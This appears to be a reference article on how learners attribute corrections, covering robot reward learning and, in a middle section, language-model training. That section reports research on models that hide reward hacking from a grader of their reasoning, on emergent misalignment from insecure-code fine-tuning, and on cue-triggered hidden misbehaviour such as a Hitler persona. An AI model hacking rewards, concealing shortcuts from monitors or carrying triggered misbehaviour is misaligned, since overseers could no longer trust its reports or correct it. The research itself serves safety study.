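*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) also lets the robot choose the form of the question. The robot can ask for a ranking, a correction, a demonstration or approval of an action, or it can track where the person looks. It seeks feedback on situations where it has been most wrong about harmful side effects. It picks a format based on how well it has learned from that format so far, how likely the person is to respond and how much effort the format requires, with a bonus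 for formats it has rarely tried.

In four simulated environments, this approach did at least as well as the alternatives. Corrections worked well on their own but needed constant supervision. The best order for combining formats varied, with demonstrations more useful before corrections in one task and after them in another. The simulated people always answered accurately, and the robot knew in advance how burdensome each format was for them. It also took a correction to mean that every other alternative was unacceptable too, which real people often wouldn't mean.

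### Giving the reason in words

In the cursor experiments, telling people the cause of an error changed part of what they learned from it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with a simulated robot in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, adding a reason to each preference. The robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. When it was learning to pick up a cube, the larger one was always red. They then swapped the colours and tested whether the learned reward still favoured the larger cube.

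| Training comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 57% | 63% | 60% | 69% |
| Preferences with reasons | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |

Ten times as much data helped much less than adding the reason "cube is larger".

To use a reason, the method converts both the sentence and the robot's path into lists of numbers, $\psi$ and $\phi$. It then splits the path into a part that lies along the direction of the reason and a remainder:

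$$\phi_{\text{reason}} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi \qquad \phi_{\text{rest}} = \phi - \phi_{\text{reason}}$$

Training pushes the first part to explain the preference. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the remainder to give both paths the same score.

The rule about features that always change together probably still holds here. The network can't learn what a larger cube looks like from the language model's numbers for "larger" alone. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the network could have taken "larger" to mean red and still fitted all its training data. But the researchers also trained it on placing cubes, where the larger one was always blue. Because the two tasks shared a reason, the difference in colour ruled out redness. The learner without reasons also had comparisons from both tasks but made less use of them.

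When no reasons were given, the outcome depended a lot on the form of the input. A reward trained only on picking up cubes, with each cube's size and colour given as numbers, was right 54% of the time after the colour swap. With camera images instead, it was right 17% of the time, so it was mostly relying on colour. In both cases, size and colour were perfectly correlated in the training data, which therefore gave no basis for choosing between them.

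Other researchers use a language model to connect words with particular measurements. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL* (a different Hwang), pair demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop." A language model marks which of the robot's 19 measurements matter for the instruction. During training, the method randomly alters the others and penalises any change in the reward:

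$$\text{penalty} = \sum_j (1-m_j)\,\lvert r(s^{(j)}) - r(s) \rvert$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if measurement $j$ matters and 0 if it doesn't, and $s^{(j)}$ is the situation with that measurement altered. If the laptop and the bowl always appear side by side, the penalty can still remove the bowl from the objective. The information that separates the two objects comes from the instruction and the language model's interpretation of it.

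A system that used the instructions without this penalty needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do equally well. Deleting the unmarked measurements was less reliable, because the language model sometimes failed to mark one that mattered. With the penalty, the robot can still use such a measurement if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. If the person says only "Stay away", the language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path to infer what they were avoiding. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, in a test with only six preferences. The demonstration and the instruction can each clarify the other, but if the path curved away from two objects, "Stay away" would remain ambiguous. The method also outperformed the alternatives on a real robot arm, though all the demonstrations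 came from two experts following assigned preferences.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which people specify the features in language and teach the reward through demonstrations. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system adds the laptop as a feature, extends it to all electronics and removes a bowl as no longer relevant. The person mentioned only the laptop, so the other two changes are guesses about what they would want, which a robot could check by asking.

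### The cost of an answer

A scene edit takes a few seconds if the object is easy to move, but the person has to know which object to move. Naming a feature is even quicker, but requires them to know what bothered them. Merker and colleagues expected their explanations to make teaching easier, but participants reported about the same workload with or without them. Of the 12 participants, five preferred the explanation and five preferred watching the robot's plan. Some found it easier to fix a path they could see, but after watching the plan, people often misidentified the feature the robot had failed to learn.

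People may not need to give a reason for every comparison. In the cube experiment, accuracy after the colour swap was 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, and 82% when all of them did. If the result holds with real people, giving fewer reasons would save them a lot of time.

More seriously, a stated reason may be wrong. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do but actually prefer a more defensive one. A robot that asked these people for reasons might become confident in the wrong objective. The simulated reasons in the cube experiment were always true, but its designers acknowledge that real ones may be unreliable.

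A true reason can also be incomplete. Someone who says they prefer a path because it avoids the laptop may also like that it is short. The stricter version of the method for learning from reasons discourages the robot from learning this second preference, because it trains the robot to score the two paths equally on everything except the stated reason. The looser version only requires the stated reason to account for more of the difference in score than everything else does. In a test with several possible reasons and a misleading background colour, the looser version was right 79% and 90% of the time on two tasks, compared with 71% and 76% for the stricter one.

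## What do language models change when their behaviour is corrected?

Someone asks a chatbot for a summary, gets 20 sentences and clicks the thumbs-down button. The summary was too long, its tone was cold and one sentence had a wrong date, but the click records none of this. Developers often train language models on feedback of this kind, either one score for a whole answer or a choice between two answers. A language model also has billions of adjustable numbers, many of which affect many kinds of answers, rather than a list of features with one weight each.

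In its simplest form, training on a score changes those numbers, $\theta$, by

$$\Delta\theta = a\,(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $R$ is the answer's score, $b$ is the average score, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to each word $y_t$, given the request $x$ and the words before it. If the score is below average, the update lowers the probability of every word in the answer, including those in the 19 sentences with correct facts, much as the robot changed the weight of every feature a push had altered. Over many answers the errors partly cancel, because harmless sentences appear in good answers as well as bad ones.

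Scoring each sentence separately removes much of this noise. If an answer's score is the sum of 20 sentence scores that vary independently and equally, it has 20 times the variance of one sentence's score. A learner then needs about 20 times as many answers to judge one kind of sentence as well from the totals as from the sentence scores. Separate scores for accuracy, tone and length show what kind of fault an answer has, but not where the fault is.

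Scoring individual sentences or rating separate qualities doesn't fully show what a correction is about. A low score for one sentence doesn't show whether it was false or rude, and a list of qualities may omit the one that bothered the reader.

The change can also be broader or shallower than the developers wanted. Training might alter a narrow habit, a general disposition or only what the model writes about its own behaviour.

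### A penalty on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

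Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that didn't contribute to any production model. During the run, words about hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

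If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the model may have written much less about its shortcuts while still mentioning most of them.

A simple example shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 1 point 40% of the time, and a grader who notices a shortcut deducts 2 points. If the grader always notices a shortcut that the model discusses, and notices a silent one with probability $q$, the average scores are:

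| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and discusses it | −1 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | $1 - 2q$ |

The silent shortcut scores best whenever $q$ is below 30%. The penalty therefore favours honest work only if the grader can spot enough shortcuts without the model's help.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, because the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote. The correction seems to have changed how the model described its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

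The accident also shows a risk of splitting feedback into parts. A separate signal for shortcuts was more specific than a single score for the whole answer, but it applied to text that the model could change while still taking the shortcuts.

### From insecure code to unrelated answers

Training can also change far more than the behaviour shown in the examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* language models, meaning they trained existing models further on a smaller set of examples. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), users in the examples asked for help with Python, and the assistant gave them code with security holes that they hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. Afterwards, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

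Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

The training examples were demonstrations rather than corrections, but they left the same kind of ambiguity as a push on a robot arm. They were consistent with a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful, and with one that is generally hostile to its users. Because all the examples were about code, they couldn't show which of these the training was supposed to produce.

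In one control, Betley and colleagues kept the assistant's insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students in a security class what to avoid. Models trained on these conversations didn't become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Neither did models trained on secure code, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause broad misalignment.

Because the insecure code was identical in both sets of examples, the request must have made the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request from a teacher explains the code without any malice on the assistant's part. (In the cursor experiment by Wang and colleagues, a stated cause likewise changed how much of their learning people kept.)

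### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

Two teams turned this observation into a method called *inoculation prompting*. They train the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) put the instruction in the *system prompt*, which comes before the conversation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) usually put it in the user's message.

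Tan and colleagues first rewrote the answers to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model answered later questions in English but still often used capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without the capitals. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals somewhat less well, so the two habits weren't perfectly separated.

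They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code examples. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. The sentence had the same effect when added to examples about reward hacking and to examples in which the assistant expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these harmless tastes had also caused some emergent misalignment, which is hard to explain if a model becomes misaligned only by imitating harmful acts.

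The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising to the model. For a choice between two options, the usual training rule changes the model's preference in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave to the option in the example. If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, $1 - p$ is 0.99 for a Spanish answer. If the instruction raises that probability to 95%, $1 - p$ falls to 0.05, so the change is about a twentieth as large. The capital letters in the training answers are still unexpected, so the model learns to use them.

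The content of the instruction matters. Telling the model that its code often has a subtle error reduced emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" was then about as effective against Spanish as an instruction that named the language. When they taught it that Alice uses capitals, "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals.

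Wichers and colleagues tested whether the method also preserves useful learning. In each of their four settings, the training examples taught both a skill and an unwanted behaviour.

| Bad habit in the examples | Added instruction | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Code that only passes the visible test | Write code that works only on this test | More correct solutions and less hacking |
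| Rating a restaurant review highly because it mentions ambiance | Reviews in the ambiance category score higher | Best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Praising the user's solution to a maths problem | Behave as if the solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, usually with slightly worse maths |
| Insulting replies to online posts | Write a mean and disrespectful reply | Less harassment with four of five wordings |

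In the first setting, every training answer was a hack, yet two of the four inoculated models wrote correct solutions more often than the model had before training. They presumably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad examples. The restaurant setting is an example of causal confusion.

To use the method, developers must know what behaviour they want to prevent and be able to describe it. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four tests), but small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. In two of the six models, inoculation also made the model more likely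 to misbehave when asked to.

### Misbehaviour that depends on the context

In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues found that several of these remedies had hidden some of the misalignment. They asked the models the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and then asked them again with a cue that resembled the training examples.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
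|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 8.7% (one question) |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | Answer as a Python string | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | Materials for a class | 7.1% |

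The third row describes the case closest to correcting a model after it has gone wrong. The additional training removed nearly all the bad behaviour, but a small amount remained in the context where the model had learned it. A developer who asked only ordinary questions would have concluded that none remained.

The last row changes the interpretation of Betley and colleagues' control. The stated purpose stopped the misalignment from showing up everywhere, but GPT-4.1 had still learned something broader than writing insecure code for teachers, since it also gave sexist answers when asked about gender roles for a class. Only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under the same cue, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

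Inoculated models had the same weakness. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers even when given harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions didn't cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

One dataset mixed 90 training examples in which the assistant's answers matched Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary ones. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Models trained on this dataset said their name was Hitler in 31% of answers to questions that used the format. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training and then removed it, which almost eliminated the behaviour in nine of ten models. But when they put the instruction back, those nine models gave Hitler's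 name nearly every time. Some also did so after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

How developers produce the training answers affects the size of this problem. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to give obviously wrong answers. When the instruction was present in testing, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's replies to the unrelated test questions were misaligned if another model had written the false answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Similar and opposite instructions caused no misalignment when GPT-4.1 had written the answers. Including the written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

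This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting when training its production models by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. The two original papers tested only fine-tuning on prepared examples. The 2026 experiments imitate some features of reinforcement learning but don't test it directly. Dubiński and colleagues still consider inoculation prompting potentially useful, because it often removes misalignment from ordinary conversations and can reduce it elsewhere.

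### Is this credit assignment?

All these experiments measured how often models behaved in certain ways under certain instructions. None of the papers presents its results as a study of credit assignment, though Tan and colleagues come closest. They suggest that a model picks up signs of malicious intent in the insecure code, and that the added instruction works by "explaining away" this intent, so that the model has less need to become malicious in general. Betley and colleagues explain the classroom control similarly.

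Credit assignment describes the outcome quite well. Several changes to the model would have reproduced the training answers, and the instruction affected which one training produced. It is less clear that anything in the model identifies why the answers were bad. The argument about surprise doesn't require this, because an answer that the model already assigns high probability to produces a small update, whatever the reason for that probability.

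The best evidence against the idea that the models learned the reason for the odd answers is that the opposite instruction also brought the Hitler persona back. If the models had linked those answers to a request for an unexpected character, a ban on such characters should have been one of the instructions least likely to have this effect. The models seem to have tied the behaviour partly to the wording or form of the instruction. But when Dubiński and colleagues instead asked for answers that a well-known person from the 20th century might have given, the persona returned only under instructions very close to that one.

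### Inferring a preference from an edit

An edit to a model's text contains more information than a score, because it shows which words the person changed and what they wanted instead. But it doesn't show why they made the change. Someone who deletes "Best regards" from an email might dislike formal closings, want shorter emails, or be writing to a close friend.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes PRELUDE, a framework in which the system describes in words the likely reason for a user's edit. Its algorithm, CIPHER, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. After a substantial edit, CIPHER prompts the model for the preference that best explains the change and stores the answer with the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their stored preferences and adds the result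 to the prompt. If the user then changes little or nothing, it stores the combined preference with the new document.

The test used 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 simulated the user and edited the text according to hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. For an email about a personal problem, for example, the preferences were for informal, conversational, short text with no closing. The table gives the total editing in tokens (words or parts of words), using the best version of CIPHER for each task.

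| What the system used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier edits | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all earlier edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Preferences from similar documents (CIPHER) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A system that learned a single preference for all documents treated edits meant for one kind of document as facts about the user in general, and its summaries needed more editing than with no learning at all.

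Less editing doesn't prove that the system found the right reason. In the email task, the version of CIPHER that needed the least editing inferred a preference closest to the correct one only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version reached 49% but needed more editing, although results varied a lot between runs. For summaries of research papers, the simulated user wanted a tweet-like style with emojis. By round 20, CIPHER had also inferred that the user liked bullet points, and this inference was still present in round 193. The user's preference didn't rule out bullet points, so the user probably had little reason to edit them out.

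People can read a stored preference like this one and delete the part about bullet points, which they can't do with a change to a model's weights. But the evidence from real people is thin. Three people were given 20 outputs to edit from CIPHER and from a system that knew the true preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's outputs unchanged and 77% of the other system's. The researchers had told them which preference to apply, so the test left out the vagueness and inconsistency of people's own wishes.

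A successor, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, does change the weights. It compares three ways of using the same edit:

- *As an example to copy.* The model learns to produce the edited text. This works poorly if the person fixed only the worst problems and left the rest.
- *As a preference.* The model learns that the edited text is better than the original, even if neither is ideal.
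- *As a cost.* The model learns to avoid answers that need a lot of editing. This reduces the edit to one number and discards what the person changed.

The researchers proved that each approach has advantages that depend on the user, the data and the model. They therefore trained a separate model with each method, and another that combines the first two methods. When people start using the system, it tries all the models and increasingly uses the ones whose answers need the least editing. On versions of the summary and email tasks, this did better than using any one kind of feedback, and it could adapt when new users edited differently from the old ones.

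Later edits therefore help determine how the system should have interpreted earlier ones, but only by favouring one whole model over another. If the best model has learned to write shorter emails when the person only wanted to drop the closing, the system will keep using it until another model's emails need less editing.

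## How far does the comparison between motor learning and reward learning hold?

When a movement goes wrong, people seem to change most the estimate they were least sure of. The original push rule ignores how sure the robot was, and changes each weight in proportion to the change in its feature. The two calculations are closer than they look, because the push rule treats all weights alike only as a result of one assumption in its derivation. (The next three subsections are this reference's own analysis, not published results.)

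### One assumption apart

Bajcsy and colleagues gave every weight the same prior variance, $a$. Suppose the robot instead starts with a covariance matrix $S$. Its diagonal holds a separate variance for each weight, and its other entries describe how errors in two weights go together. The prior is then

$$P(w) \propto e^{-\frac{1}{2}(w - w_{\text{old}})^\top S^{-1} (w - w_{\text{old}})}$$

Everything else in the derivation stays the same. Writing $\Delta F$ for $F_{\text{pushed}} - F_{\text{planned}}$, the best weights maximise

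$$-w \cdot \Delta F - \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w_{\text{old}})^\top S^{-1} (w - w_{\text{old}})$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $-\Delta F - S^{-1}(w - w_{\text{old}}) = 0$, and so

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - S\,(F_{\text{pushed}} - F_{\text{planned}})$$

If $S$ is diagonal, each weight changes by its variance times the change in its feature, with the sign reversed. The Kalman filter that divides a movement error between body and world also changes each estimate in proportion to its variance times its effect on the error. A cause therefore gets a lot of credit only if the learner was unsure about it and it could have produced the error.

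When the variances are equal, the update reduces to the rule that updates every feature. No choice of $S$ gives the one-feature rule, because the robot sets $S$ before the push, and the one-feature rule uses a separate step to select its feature afterwards.

The variance-weighted rule also avoids a weakness of the one-feature rule, which can select a different feature when the units change. With variance weighting, if a designer switches from centimetres to metres and converts the variances to match, the robot learns the same thing. But the designer still needs a source for the variances.

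### A push with a large side effect

Suppose a push moves the arm from its straight path to a detour, which changes closeness to the laptop by −0.2 and path length by +0.5. The robot's estimate of how much the laptop matters is uncertain (variance 1), but its estimate of how much people mind long paths is fairly certain (variance 0.1). The one-feature rule changes only the weight on path length, because that feature changed most. The variance-weighted rule raises the laptop weight by 0.2 and lowers the path-length weight by only 0.05.

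The starting weights in the table are 0.1 for the laptop and 0.4 for length. The person repeats the same push until the arm takes the detour by itself, and then somebody removes the laptop. The two older rules use a learning rate of 1.

| Rule | Pushes needed | Final weights (laptop, length) | Path on an empty table |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 1 | (0.3, −0.1) | Detour |
| One feature | 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | Detour |
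| Variance-weighted | 3 | (0.7, 0.25) | Straight |
| Variance-weighted, variances swapped | 1 | (0.12, −0.1) | Detour |

Only the third robot has learned to avoid the laptop without also learning to favor long paths. It needed three pushes because it is slow to change the length weight. If the variances are swapped, the rule makes the same mistake as the older rules.

With the wrong variances, the variance-weighted robot can also do worse than the one-feature robot. For example, a person might not care about the laptop but want the arm to swing wide so that they can see it coming. The one-feature robot gets this right after one push. The variance-weighted robot takes three pushes to learn the detour, then goes straight once the laptop is gone. The person has to push it six more times on the empty table before it swings wide there, and it still has an unwanted laptop weight of 0.7.

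With these feature changes, the laptop weight moves more than the length weight only if the prior variance for length is less than 0.4 times the prior variance for the laptop. Which feature the push is taken to be about therefore depends much more on the prior than on the push itself.

In one of Losey and O'Malley's simulations of their Kalman filter, the robot began with a variance of 0.01 for a weight it nearly knew and 1 for a weight it didn't know. The filter's advantage held there too, but the variances were unusually accurate. In both of their main simulations, every starting weight was exactly one standard deviation from its true value, which a real designer couldn't count on.

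### The third push counts as much as the first

In the two-source example, the filter predicts 5 cm of the 6 cm disturbance after one exposure. If the disturbance returns, the error is therefore only 1 cm, and the body and world estimates change by about 0.36 cm and 0.09 cm. The variance of the body estimate has also fallen, from 4 to about 1.3.

The variance-weighted push rule does neither. Each of the three pushes in the example raised the laptop weight by 0.2, because the formula contains only the feature change, not the difference between the push and what the robot expected. The robot doesn't become more certain either. Its approximate probability for a push is the exponential of a straight-line function of the weights, and multiplying a bell curve by such an exponential moves the centre of the curve without narrowing it, so $S$ stays the same however many pushes the robot receives.

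The filter can also revise an old attribution when later evidence gives more information about one of the causes. A push rule with a diagonal $S$ can't, so if later evidence shows that the laptop matters a lot, the rule won't restore the weight it earlier took from path length.

In practice, the person supplies some of the missing feedback. Once the arm takes an acceptable path, they stop pushing and the weights stop changing. But this works only while somebody is watching and willing to step in.

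The difference is smaller in Losey and O'Malley's version. They assume that the person tries to show the best possible path, and the robot's plan is its best guess at that path. The feature change is therefore the filter's prediction error, and it shrinks as the plan improves. Their version assumes more about people than the original rule, which assumes only that the nudged path is better than the planned one. If someone nudges the arm a little in the right direction, the filter treats the nudged path as a noisy measurement of what they want, so it interprets the small nudge as a sign that the plan was nearly right.

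### Comparing the findings

| | Errors in movement | Corrections from people | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior uncertainty | The less certain source changes more | The less certain weight changes more, if the robot tracks uncertainty | Closely in form |
| Discounting | People correct small imposed rotations but barely correct their own scatter | Some robots learn less from pushes that waste effort | Loosely, since a robot can't observe the person's motor command |
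| Protecting what was learned | People seem to keep separate memories for different situations | Push rules keep one set of weights, though some text systems store preferences by type of document | Partly |
| Instructions | A stated cause changes some learning, but automatic recalibration continues | A stated reason can show which feature mattered | Partly |
| Changing one thing at a time | Experimenters switch the hand or the cup | A person moves the laptop while the robot repeats its path | Same logic, different purpose |

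The last row shows the most practical similarity. Kong and colleagues changed the hand or the cup to test what people had already blamed, while Ngui and colleagues have the person change the scene to teach the robot what to blame. Both methods work because only one explanation can account for the difference.

Protecting stored estimates is harder to apply to reward learning. In 2008, Berniker and Kording also tested a version of their model with two modules, each with its own estimates of body and world. One represented ordinary reaching and the other adapted to the force. When the force stopped, the resulting errors made the second module improbable, so the model switched back to the first before either had changed much. A robot could similarly keep separate weights for different users or rooms. But a moving hand produces an error on every reach, while a robot whose situation has changed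 may receive no feedback until someone corrects it.

Both fields also distinguish a quick fix from lasting learning. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* gives the example of a rifleman whose misaligned sight makes every shot land 10 degrees to the right. He can aim 10 degrees to the left or realign the sight. Li and colleagues describe a similar division in robotics, where shared control lets a person redirect a robot's current movement without changing its later behavior. A correction to a robot may call for only a quick fix.

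### What else could the person have done?

A person chooses a correction, and the options they passed up are evidence too. A cursor that lands to the right of a target had no options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as choices of this sort. Their model needs the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person had, and a *grounding* $\psi$ that turns each option into robot behaviour. For a push, the grounding is the bent path. For an off switch, it is whatever the robot had done so far, followed by standing still. With costs instead of rewards, the probability of choosing $c$ is

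$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, w \cdot F(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{-\beta\, w \cdot F(\psi(c'))}}$$

The three explanations for the first push in the coffee example were tied. The table below applies the formula to them with $\beta = 10$. In the middle column, the person could only push the arm sideways or do nothing. In the last column, they could also have lifted the arm, which would have raised the cup by 0.2 and changed nothing else.

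| Weights (laptop, height, length) | Sideways push, if the alternative was nothing | Sideways push, if lifting was also possible |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 95% | 91% |
| (1, 0, 1) | 95% | 91% |
| (0, −3, 0) | 95% | 5% |

Someone who wanted only a higher cup would almost certainly have lifted it, so the push is strong evidence against that explanation, although it doesn't distinguish between the other two. The original derivation began with a similar comparison, but replacing the integral with Laplace's approximation removed the alternatives, so the tie results partly from saving time.

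The robot usually has to guess which options the person had, and it can guess wrong. If a shelf above the arm made lifting impossible, the middle column is the right one, and a robot using the last column would wrongly dismiss a person who did want the cup higher. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could end up with a worse objective than a designer would have written by hand.

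The same reasoning applies to words. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said that. The type of feedback is also informative, because someone who switches the robot off has decided that a push wouldn't be enough.

None of this requires the person to be teaching. Jeon and colleagues point out that people can reveal what they want without trying to, and include some corrections among their examples. Someone who shoves the robot's arm to save their laptop may not care what the robot learns.

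### Teachers who adapt to the learner

A person who does mean to teach may choose a correction for what the robot will learn from it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot learning whether it may cross the grass. Suppose that when the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere takes the grass half the time and the pavement otherwise, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

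Now the robot sees someone on the pavement. If it started undecided and assumes the person is just walking, it should put the chance that the grass is forbidden at two thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, it should be certain that the grass is forbidden, but that certainty would be a mistake if the person was just walking.

Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer for a robot to assume people aren't teaching. A robot that assumes this and meets a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects a teacher and meets someone who isn't teaching. This is because a teacher, by definition, helps the first robot at least as much as a non-teacher does, and no robot does better with a non-teacher than the first robot, which is designed for one.

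They also tested both robots on existing data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Even with participants who knew that a learner would watch them, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse, though not significantly. One likely reason is that people varied in how much they taught, but estimating this separately for each person didn't help.

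Teachers also need to know what the learner has understood. In the simulations from *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), teachers who received feedback from the learner could mostly track its progress, while those without feedback significantly overestimated it.

People's standards also change with the learner. They overcorrected a competent robot arm and let more of an incompetent one's failures pass. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because people expect more from a competent robot and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

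If people know that a robot changes only one weight at a time, they can adapt by correcting one feature at a time, which makes the learning rule's assumption true. By contrast, when someone learns to reach against a force, the force doesn't become easier to interpret because of how the person learns.

### There is no ruler for what people want

An experimenter who rotates a cursor by 30 degrees knows exactly what the participant has to learn. Bajcsy and colleagues could not observe what their participants wanted, so they chose the objective themselves and showed people the behaviour to aim for. Li and colleagues also assigned objectives. These experiments therefore have a correct answer, but they test whether people can communicate someone else's wishes. Wang and Fitzgerald used corrections that people gave in their own way, and could check the learned values only indirectly.

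Motor researchers know the true cause of an error but have to infer what the participant blamed, whereas robotics researchers can read the robot's attribution from its weights but can't observe what the person meant. When a robot learning from real users attributes a correction to the wrong feature, the mistake will therefore rarely be detected unless someone later notices the robot behaving wrongly.

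People's preferences may also change, or people may not know exactly what they want. Losey and O'Malley allow for this by letting the weights change slightly between corrections. Muscles also change as they tire, but a researcher can measure fatigue more easily than a change in what someone wants.

### Body and world are not parts of an objective

The source estimation model does not have to learn a goal, because Berniker and Kording assume that people are trying to make straight, smooth movements. They acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what the nervous system is optimising.

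In motor learning, the model estimates physical facts, and physics determines how each one should generalise. Physics doesn't determine how a person's preference should generalise, so two people could give the same push but differ on whether a preference about laptops extends to tablets, or whether it still applies when the cup has a lid.

The numbers from motor experiments therefore can't serve as settings for a reward learner. For example, the split between hand and cup can't be used to decide how uncertain a robot should be about laptops compared with path length. The findings apply more directly to faults outside the objective, such as a misplaced camera or a worn joint. A robot could divide its movement errors between these faults much as the model does.

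### Has anyone joined the two fields?

No published work seems to use findings on how people divide movement errors to decide which part of an objective a correction should change. Losey and O'Malley's filter comes closest mathematically, and Ngui and colleagues' scene edits come closest in their logic, but neither paper cites research on human motor learning.

Garibbo, Ludwig and colleagues (2022) connect motor learning with reward in *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa*. They simulated a task in which the learner sees a mirror image of where its reach landed. People get worse at this task at first. If the hand lands to the left of the target but appears on the right, they correct to the left and miss by more. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms kept improving, because none used the observed landing point to choose the direction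 of its next correction.

The researchers then built an algorithm that does, based on this chain of derivatives:

$$\frac{dr}{d\phi} = \frac{dr}{dy}\,\frac{dy}{da}\,\frac{da}{d\phi}$$

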